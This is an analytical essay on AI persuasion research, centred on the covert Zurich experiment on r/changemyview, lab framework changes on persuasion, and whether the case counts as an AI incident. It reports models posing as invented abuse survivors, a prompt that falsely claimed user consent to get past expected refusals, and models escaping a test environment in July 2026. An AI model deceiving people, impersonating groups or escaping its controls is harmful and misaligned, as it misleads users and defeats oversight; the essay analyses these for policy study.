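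The public version of o1 refused to write the political messages because OpenAI had trained it to refuse political persuasion tasks. But OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 argued for political positions in the British experiments published in *Science*.

### What the moderators' comparison leaves out

The moderators were right that OpenAI's test was easier to justify. OpenAI doesn't mention asking the forum's users for permission to use their posts, but reading public posts is much less intrusive than replying to them as an invented abuse survivor. OpenAI's evaluators also knew they were evaluating arguments.

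However, the test didn't answer the Zurich researchers' question, because its evaluators weren't defending their own opinions. OpenAI could have partly addressed this without deceiving anyone by checking whether its evaluators gave higher ratings to human replies that had earned deltas, but it doesn't report doing so.

The percentiles from the two studies aren't comparable either. The Zurich researchers ranked users by how often their comments earned a delta, while OpenAI compared individual replies. A user who earns a delta 17% of the time would rank near the top of the forum and still fail to persuade in most discussions.

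### Persuasion as a tracked risk

OpenAI ran these tests because its rules required them. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, set out how the company would monitor catastrophic risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, autonomous models, and persuasion. OpenAI argued that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, while a model could produce persuasive content up to its own level of ability at almost no cost.

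| Risk level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person |
| High | Persuade about as well as a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue to develop it only if the risk was High or lower. A High rating for persuasion could therefore have stopped a release.

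The levels were hard to apply. OpenAI didn't define a "country-wide change agent", and someone who can sway a nation is far more persuasive than a randomly chosen person. The elite debaters and canvassers whom newer models beat in 2026 are somewhere in between. Had the levels still been in force, OpenAI would have had to decide, with little guidance from the framework, whether beating such people counts as High. Scoring 95% on a test with Reddit replies isn't an obvious substitute for that guidance.

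### The removal in April 2025

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside the framework. That was 11 days before the moderators told r/changemyview about the Zurich experiment, so the public scandal can't have influenced the decision. The EPFL preprint had been available for a year, but OpenAI doesn't mention it as a reason.

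According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the new version tracks only risks that meet five criteria:

- Someone can identify a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is "net new", so nobody could have caused it in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021.
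- The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, but it doesn't say which ones persuasion fails. It may fail "net new", since governments ran propaganda campaigns long before 2021, although OpenAI's 2023 argument about cost suggests that cheap persuasion would be new. Persuasion rarely causes immediate harm, and its effects often fade, but a country can't easily rerun an election. Severity is the hardest criterion to judge, because propaganda can contribute to a war, but it would be difficult to show how many deaths a model's arguments had caused.

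A stricter definition of harm can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI included persuasion in the 2023 framework even though that framework also covered only risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. The five criteria were new, and OpenAI says it drew partly on Meta's safety framework in developing them.

OpenAI's 2023 persuasion category included deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. The new framework lists both among the abilities OpenAI wants to research further, as part of its concern about models that evade safeguards or carry out long operations on their own. The framework no longer covers the ability to change the opinions of large numbers of people.

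OpenAI now relies on rules and monitoring to address that risk. It prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, restricts political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse such as covert campaigns to shape public opinion. It also supports technical standards and state laws that would help people trace where digital content came from. Those standards and laws may help with fake photographs, but they would do little about AI text pasted into a Reddit comment.

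### Was it reasonable to drop it?

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, Fortune, 2025) collected reactions the day after the announcement. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs" and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, thought OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might give risks lower priority just as their models came close to posing them.

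An AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous defended the decision. He said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack, so it seemed reasonable to deal with malicious uses through the terms of service. His point about ambiguity is fair, because the same ability can talk someone out of a conspiracy theory, and a percentile score does not distinguish that use from a malicious one.

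The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a research category. This seems to be the strongest criticism, because OpenAI created those categories for risks that need more study but don't meet all its criteria, and a plausible risk that is hard to measure would appear to belong there. OpenAI says it continues to study the persuasive capabilities of its models, but the framework doesn't commit the company to publishing its findings.

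OpenAI's old framework, which tracked persuasion, was still in force when the company released the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. British researchers later found that version much more persuasive than its predecessor. Tracking persuasion evidently didn't guarantee that the public would learn of such increases, and OpenAI has even less reason to look for them now that it has stopped tracking them.

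### Anthropic's study and the providers' rules

Anthropic published a persuasion study in April 2024, shortly after the EPFL preprint. Its researchers asked 3,832 people how much they agreed with a claim, showed them a short argument by a Claude model or a human, and asked again. Each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the last, and the arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, were not significantly more or less persuasive than the human ones. The researchers chose topics on which people were unlikely to have firm opinions, and each participant read only one argument. The study is therefore consistent with the early results for static messages and doesn't contradict the larger effects that other researchers later found in conversations.

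Claude was most persuasive when the researchers allowed it to make things up. Telling a large Llama model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive in the British experiments, so the effect may depend on the model or the format. When Anthropic published the Claude study, it pointed out that its rules forbid deceptive influence campaigns, political campaigning and lobbying.

The Zurich comments seem to have broken rules of all three companies whose models produced them. OpenAI's usage policies at the time prohibited developers from generating false online engagement, such as comments, and required them to make sure automated systems disclosed that they were AI. Anthropic prohibited people from presenting Claude's output as human writing or using it to convince someone they were talking to a human. Meta's terms for Llama 3.1 banned passing off the model's output as human and creating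 fake online engagement.

The researchers could reply that a person reviewed and posted every comment, so no automated system was talking to anyone. That might exempt them from OpenAI's disclosure rule, but not from the other rules. The rules on politics are less relevant because the comments covered many topics and didn't campaign for a candidate. OpenAI's ban on impersonation probably doesn't apply, because it protects real individuals and organizations, and the abuse survivor was invented.

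Read literally, such rules would also prohibit some research that participants agreed to. Hackenburg and Margetts, for example, instructed GPT-4 to pass as human in their experiment. A provider would have little reason to punish researchers who get consent and explain everything afterwards, but the wording leaves that to the provider's discretion. None of the three companies appears to have said publicly whether it took action against the Zurich team.

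In its o3-mini report of 31 January 2025, OpenAI said it was already using live monitoring and targeted investigations to detect this kind of misuse, including influence operations and political activities. The Zurich experiment was running at the time, and one of its three versions was a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o, which outsiders can train and use only through OpenAI or a partner such as Microsoft. OpenAI has not said that it noticed the experiment.

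Developers would have found it hard to notice their models being used to write persuasive forum replies. A request for such a reply looks much like one from a student practising for a debate, and the company can't easily see where the text ends up. Meta had even less chance of noticing, because anyone can download Llama 3.1 and run it on their own computers.

### Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation

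When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Mowshowitz noted that comparable frameworks by other companies didn't include it either. Google DeepMind then added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, and said the addition built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Google's risk category covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, according to the definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). This is narrower than OpenAI's old category. OpenAI's 2023 framework would have counted a model that wins arguments with accurate facts as persuasive, but Google is concerned with manipulation that could lead to severe harm.

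In March 2026, Google DeepMind published the tests behind this category. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The models tried to influence simulated investment decisions and preferences for dietary supplements, among other things. They were least effective at manipulating people on health. Success in one area didn't predict success in another, which is a reason to distrust any single score for how persuasive a model is, including OpenAI's percentile.

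The models used manipulative tactics most often when they were explicitly instructed to. King cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

Google released all the materials needed to run the studies, so outside researchers can repeat them with other companies' models. It says it is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically on subjects where people hold deep personal beliefs. The Zurich researchers had posted comments on such subjects without asking users for consent.

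Google kept harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside cyberattacks and weapons, in version 3.1 of its framework, released on 17 April 2026, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. King still calls the level at which manipulation would become a severe risk "exploratory".

### OpenAI's second framework

New laws have since required OpenAI to address manipulation again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It lists harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1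 billion in damage.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still applies and still leaves out persuasion. Only the document that OpenAI wrote to comply with the law names manipulation as a systemic risk. The two don't contradict each other, because they define harm differently.

In the new document, OpenAI also commits to little on manipulation. It estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, and defines three levels of capability for them, but does neither for manipulation. It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, and argues that monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with influence operations than testing a model beforehand.

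Monitoring can reveal who is running a campaign, which no test before release can do. Another reason to monitor is that Kalla's field experiment suggests a model's persuasiveness in a test is a poor guide to its influence in everyday use. But monitoring requests shows what users asked a model to write, not whether the text changed a reader's mind. To learn that, the public still depends on experiments like the ones outside researchers ran in 2024 and 2025.

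## Whether the finding or the deployment was the incident

The Zurich researchers reported that AI comments could change minds on Reddit, after testing them on people who hadn't agreed to take part. They thought the finding was important enough to justify the method, while their critics mostly objected to the method. Whether the finding or the deployment was an "AI incident" depends on the definition, and the OECD's leads to a different answer from the European Union's. The models were already on the market, so the deployment in dispute is the researchers' use of them on the forum.

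### Actual and potential harm

In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) proposed definitions for the OECD, a policy organization of mostly wealthy countries. An event is an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to actual harm, and an AI hazard if it "could plausibly" lead to such harm. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" but not an ordinary one.

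| | People | Infrastructure | Rights | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident (OECD) | Injury or harm to health | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | Harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious AI incident (OECD) | Death or serious harm to health | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious violations or breaches | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
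| Serious incident (AI Act) | Death or serious harm to health | Serious and irreversible disruption | Breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Serious harm to property or the environment |

The AI Act leaves out communities, which matters for a case in which people worried about the damage to a forum.

Perset and Aranda's clarifications make the OECD definition broad. "Use" includes intentional misuse. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and a community can be people who share an activity, as the users of r/changemyview do. Disinformation and hate speech count as breaches of fundamental rights, and near misses count as hazards.

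The EPFL debates don't meet the definition of an incident. Participants agreed to take part, were paid and learned afterwards whether they had debated GPT-4, and the researchers reported no harm. Becoming more willing to abolish the penny after a debate is a change of mind, which is not a recognized harm.

The experiment itself was not much of a hazard, but it may have revealed one. It showed that a cheap, widely available model can argue at least as well as an average person.

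### What harm the Zurich experiment did

| Kind of harm | What people have shown | What is only plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Users were angry, and a moderator said he felt violated | Lasting distress, for example in a survivor who trusted an invented one |
| Rights | The researchers guessed posters' ethnicity and politics without asking, and the AI posed as members of various groups | That this broke a law that protects fundamental rights |
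| Community | The experiment broke the forum's rules, and the moderators spent more than a month dealing with it | A lasting loss of trust in the forum |
| Beliefs | Users awarded 137 deltas | Lasting changes of opinion, or beliefs that rest on invented experience |

The researchers and their critics disagree about how bad the psychological effects were. In their apology, quoted by Research Live, the researchers regretted "the discomfort that the study may have caused". Samia Hurst, the Geneva bioethicist, told Horizons that participants could have been humiliated, or that something the AI wrote could have triggered them. She was describing possible harms, and nobody appears to have documented a case. Anger at researchers is also very different from harm to mental health. The OECD definition sets no threshold, so the anger might or might not qualify, and Perset and Aranda concede that psychological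 harm is hard to assess.

The evidence about rights is better because it doesn't depend on how anyone felt. In a comment 404 Media quotes, one of the AI accounts wrote "as a Black man" that being Black was an ideal subject for a "victim game". Readers would have taken this for a Black man's view of Black people, but no such man existed. It seems fair to call that disinformation, even if a real person might hold the same opinion.

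Whether the profiling broke the law is a separate question, and no court or regulator has publicly ruled on it. European data protection law gives extra protection to information about ethnicity and political opinions, but the posts were public and the lead researcher's relationship with the university at the time is unclear. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment wrong "on both a moral and legal level", but his company was threatening to sue.

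Harm to the community is probably the easiest claim to defend under the OECD definition, because the forum exists so that people can argue in good faith, and the researchers secretly used it for something else. The definition also covers a "series of events", so it doesn't matter that most single comments did little or no damage. The evidence supports calling the deployment an incident, though a mild one.

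### The narrower European test

Under the AI Act, the case looks much weaker. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "serious incident" for high-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest duties. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, such as misclassifications, drops in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour. It treats an incident as the cause of a harm if the harm wouldn't otherwise have occurred in the same form. It counts breaches of fundamental rights only if they are significant and large-scale, as when a recruitment system rejects applicants because of their ethnicity.

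The Zurich experiment doesn't fit this definition well. The comments persuaded people, as the researchers intended, and the personalized version profiled a few hundred posters at most. Serious harm to health can include psychological illness, but only if it stops people from functioning normally in daily life, and nobody has reported such a case.

The guidance also limits causation to systems that people use for their intended purpose or misuse in a "reasonably foreseeable" way. This limit is less favourable to the companies than it looks, because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had foreseen some of what the researchers did and had rules against it. But the test concerns what the provider of a high-risk system could foresee, and the Zurich set-up probably wasn't high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a system's intended purpose decides whether it is high-risk. Arguing with strangers about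 teachers' pay isn't obviously among the listed high-risk areas, although these include democratic practices.

The duty to report wouldn't have applied anyway, because the European Commission's *Article 73* places it on companies that provide high-risk systems, not on researchers who use a chatbot. The rules for such systems also won't apply before December 2027, and the guidance was still a draft when the Commission published it for comment in September 2025. An event that fails the reporting test may still be harmful, since the test is meant to decide which reports authorities need to read. The Commission says that without it, authorities would receive many reports that require no action.

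### The case that the capability matters most

Someone who thinks that the outrage missed the point could argue:

1. Language models can change people's minds in real discussions without anyone noticing that a machine is writing.
2. Anyone can use the same models, including people who would never disclose it.
3. Such people could do far more damage than a research team that posted a few comments a day.
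4. The discovery therefore matters more than the experiment that produced it.

The researchers thought along these lines. In *Can AI Change Your View?*, they warn of election interference and urge platforms to build better detection.

Even if the argument is sound, the finding was not an incident, because calculating a percentage doesn't hurt anyone. The argument's defenders can accept this and reply that they care about danger, whatever the OECD calls it. That is reasonable, but it gives up any claim about which event was the incident, and it doesn't excuse the deployment. If anyone can manipulate a forum, platforms have a reason to prepare, but that doesn't justify researchers doing it first.

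The premises are also weaker than they sound. People did award deltas, but the comparison with humans was the weakest part of the study, and in Kalla's field experiment eight weeks of quiet persuasion barely moved people's opinions. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the difficult one. r/changemyview supplies the attention because its users come to read arguments, but few places work this way, and a campaign would have to find them.

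Anyone can use the models. The versions that earned the most deltas used commercial models, a publicly downloadable one and good instructions, with no special training. Keeping the accounts visible was harder because Reddit's filters hid most of them, though a more careful operator might do better.

### The case that the deployment was the incident

The moderators' complaint leads to another argument:

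1. The comments misled users about who was talking to them, the AI posed as members of particular groups, and some comments drew on guesses about the poster's personal details.
2. Doing this to people without their agreement harms them or violates their rights.
3. The researchers used AI systems to do it.
4. The deployment was therefore an AI incident.

The moderators' statement, as 9to5Mac reproduces it, objects that the researchers had targeted posters "in personal ways that they did not sign up for".

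The argument depends mostly on the second premise. People's rights can be violated without their noticing, though an opponent could say that a poster who read a polite counterargument, ignored it and never learned where it came from had lost nothing. Someone who steams open a neighbour's letters and reseals them has violated the neighbour's privacy, even if the neighbour never finds out. Reddit posts are public, so the comparison is imperfect. The profiling is closer to following a person through public places for weeks and writing down what their habits suggest about their politics. Most people would object to that too, though the law may treat it differently.

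The OECD definition covers harm caused by using AI as a tool, so it makes no difference if an opponent argues that people did all this. The AI's part is also hard to dismiss, because the researchers told the moderators that they hadn't written any of the comments themselves.

If the deployment was the whole incident, as this argument holds, banning the accounts ends it, but another operator can still use the same models on another forum.

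### A hazard and an incident

The OECD's distinction allows a third answer:

1. Incidents involve actual harm, and hazards involve potential harm.
2. A persuasive model that anyone can use could plausibly lead to harmful manipulation.
3. The Zurich deployment did cause harm.
4. The capability is therefore a hazard, and the deployment was an incident.

One objection is that the second premise makes almost everything a hazard, because a telephone could also plausibly lead to fraud. Perset and Aranda partly answer this by including elements of a system's design, training and operating context among their hazards, not "simply AI models in general." They also describe risk as depending on the probability and severity of harm. That makes it possible to ask about a specific situation, such as persuasive models on an anonymous forum with no way to tell who wrote a comment.

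The Zurich experiment shows that a small team can keep AI accounts talking to strangers for months without those strangers raising the alarm. It is much weaker evidence for the claim in the headlines, that models out-argue nearly everyone. AI accounts like these are a hazard even without superhuman persuasion, because an account that argues only as well as an ordinary user can still be used to post about an invented trauma.

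The labels "hazard" and "incident" only separate what could happen from what has happened. Under the OECD definitions, a serious AI hazard could lead to deaths or a disaster, which would be worse than a mild incident. This addresses another objection, that "hazard" sounds like a lesser problem and that calling the capability a hazard could lead people to neglect the larger danger.

The availability of the models in a setting where nobody can spot them could cause harm. The finding is evidence of this, so calling the finding itself a hazard is still imprecise. Publishing it might add slightly to the danger by teaching someone the method, but the researchers had combined commercial models with fairly obvious instructions, so there wasn't much to learn.

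### A breach of research ethics and nothing more

Some people would reject the AI label altogether:

1. In an AI incident, a system fails or does something its users didn't want.
2. The models did what the researchers told them to do.
3. The wrong lay in experimenting on people without permission, which researchers can do with or without AI.
4. The experiment was therefore a breach of research ethics and not an AI incident.

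The first premise agrees with the Commission's draft guidance and contradicts the OECD definition, which includes misuse. So people who accept the other premises can still disagree about the conclusion. Facts about the experiment won't settle that disagreement, because it depends on what a record of incidents is for. The Zurich experiment would be very useful to forum moderators but of little use to a developer who wants to know how models break.

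In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), this was reportable under the AI Act, though similar events in future may not be. Like the Zurich experiment, it began as a test of what models can do. But because the models left the test environment, it counts as an AI incident under the narrow premise, and the Zurich experiment doesn't.

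It's also doubtful that the Zurich models were only following instructions. The profiling instructions that 404 Media published don't ask for an invented biography, but they cover only the guesses about posters, so the researchers may have asked for one elsewhere. If they didn't, the models made up rape survivors and trauma counsellors without being asked, which was at least unexpected behaviour until a researcher read the comment and posted it anyway. The same instructions told the model, falsely, that users had consented, and that it needn't "worry about ethical implications". Perhaps the researchers expected the model to refuse otherwise, in which case it complied partly because of the false claim.

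Finally, an experiment can be both a breach of research ethics and an AI incident, but the conclusion treats the two labels as alternatives. When a drunk driver hits a cyclist, the police record both a crime and a road accident.

### Four changes to the case

Changing one feature of the experiment at a time shows which feature each argument depends on.

| What changes | Capability matters most | Deployment was the incident | Hazard and incident | Ethics breach only |
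|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users consent to the same comments | Equally important | No incident | Hazard only | No breach |
| Human writers carry out the same deception | Says nothing about AI | Same wrong, but no AI | Neither | Same breach |
| The covert comments persuade nobody | Little to report | Still an incident | Still an incident, smaller hazard | Same breach |
| A laboratory finds the same effect | Equally important | No incident | Hazard only | No breach |

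Users could hardly have agreed to this exact experiment, since they would then have known about it. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article suggested asking members in general terms whether researchers could break the rules and post deceptively, and cited the ethicist Sissela Bok on getting consent for a type of secret. General consent would remove much of the wrong, but it would fall short of the AI Act's standard for testing in real-world conditions, which requires that people learn about all aspects relevant to their decision. It also wouldn't cover people who only read the forum, or the groups whose members the AI impersonated.

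Replacing the AI with human writers gives the most support to the view that the experiment was only an ethics breach. The 1,783 comments come to about 15 a day over four months, which one or two people could write. Profiling by hand would be tedious but possible. If a third of the 1,061 posts were in the personalized group, a person would have to read up to 35,000 posts and comments, or about 150 hours of reading at 15 seconds each. So at this scale AI saved the researchers perhaps a few months of work, and the deception didn't depend on it. At a hundred times the scale, the work would take hundreds of people and be impractical without AI.

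That suggests the AI label explains little about why the experiment was wrong. The real event could still be an AI incident, because it did use AI, even if the same wrong could have been done without it.

About 1,650 of the experiment's 1,783 comments earned no delta, but the people who received them were deceived just as much as those who were persuaded. Critics objected without waiting for the results, so the harm they saw did not depend on persuasion. Persuasion may still make the harm worse, because a poster who changes their mind after reading an invented story now holds a view for a false reason.

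The EPFL debates come close to a laboratory version of the Zurich experiment. GPT-4 debated participants who weren't told whether their opponent was human, used their personal details and changed their stated opinions, but they had agreed to take part. The study attracted headlines about persuasive machines, and expert critics questioned its sample and setting. A moderator drew a similar distinction, telling Retraction Watch that the Zurich team was "actively manipulating" members and not just observing data.

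The laboratory and no-persuasion cases fit the combined answer best, because a persuasive effect caused no incident without a covert deployment, and a covert deployment would have been objectionable even if it had persuaded no one. The human-writers case is the main reason for doubt, though it casts more doubt on whether the AI label is important than on whether it is accurate.

### Unauthorized by whom

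The moderators and the press called the experiment "unauthorized". The word covers five kinds of missing permission:

- **Users** never had a chance to agree or refuse.
- **Moderators** would have refused, and their rules already prohibited the comments.
- **Reddit** said that its user agreement and its rules prohibited the experiment.
- **The ethics committee** had advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules but couldn't stop them, so the experiment was neither clearly authorized nor forbidden.
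- **The model providers** gave the researchers access to their models, but their terms appear to have prohibited using them in this way.

Reddit's permission can't replace its users' permission. Retraction Watch notes that OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit to train its models on the site's content. Even if that agreement also covers the persuasion test that OpenAI ran on posts from r/changemyview, the users who wrote those posts didn't negotiate it. If Reddit had approved the Zurich experiment, the posters would still have been talking to invented people.

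Authorization isn't part of the OECD's definition. A system can cause harm even if everyone approved its use, and breaking a provider's terms doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. The users' lack of consent does help establish a violation of their rights, and the lack of permission from the moderators supports the claim of harm to a community. The other three authorizations matter more for deciding who should answer for the harm. If OpenAI had signed off on the experiment, for example, it would share the blame, but the users would be no worse off.

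The Zurich experiment was an unauthorized deployment, but that does not explain why it was an incident. If the university, Reddit and all three developers had approved the covert study, it would have been authorized in most senses of the word and would still have deceived the same people.

### Whether the date of discovery matters

Salvi and colleagues released their preprint in March 2024, eight months before the first Zurich comment and 13 months before the public learned of the experiment. The Zurich draft cites it. If the discovery that GPT-4 can out-persuade people was the incident, it happened in 2024 and didn't involve Reddit. The Zurich team could claim only the new but much narrower finding that something similar works on people who don't know they are in a study.

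A hazard exists before anyone measures it. The EPFL team used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was presumably just as persuasive before anyone tested it. Discovery matters because people who know about a danger have less excuse for ignoring it. By November 2024, the researchers had read enough about persuasive AI to cite a dozen studies of it. They expected an effect on users and their plan depended on it, so they can't say that one would have surprised them.

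Findings can also change after publication. In September 2026, the EPFL researchers withdrew their claim that personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. Anyone who had recorded that claim as an incident in 2024 would now have a record of something that may not have happened. Recalculating the Zurich results might lower the comments' measured success rate, but the researchers would still have posted them.

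The researchers profiled and misled people during the deployment, from November 2024 to March 2025. The anger came after 26 April, when the moderators told the forum about it. These were different harms in the same series of events, and only the anger depended on disclosure.

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If the operation is covert, that period may never begin. The Zurich case became public because the researchers contacted the moderators themselves, which an operator with worse intentions would have no reason to do.
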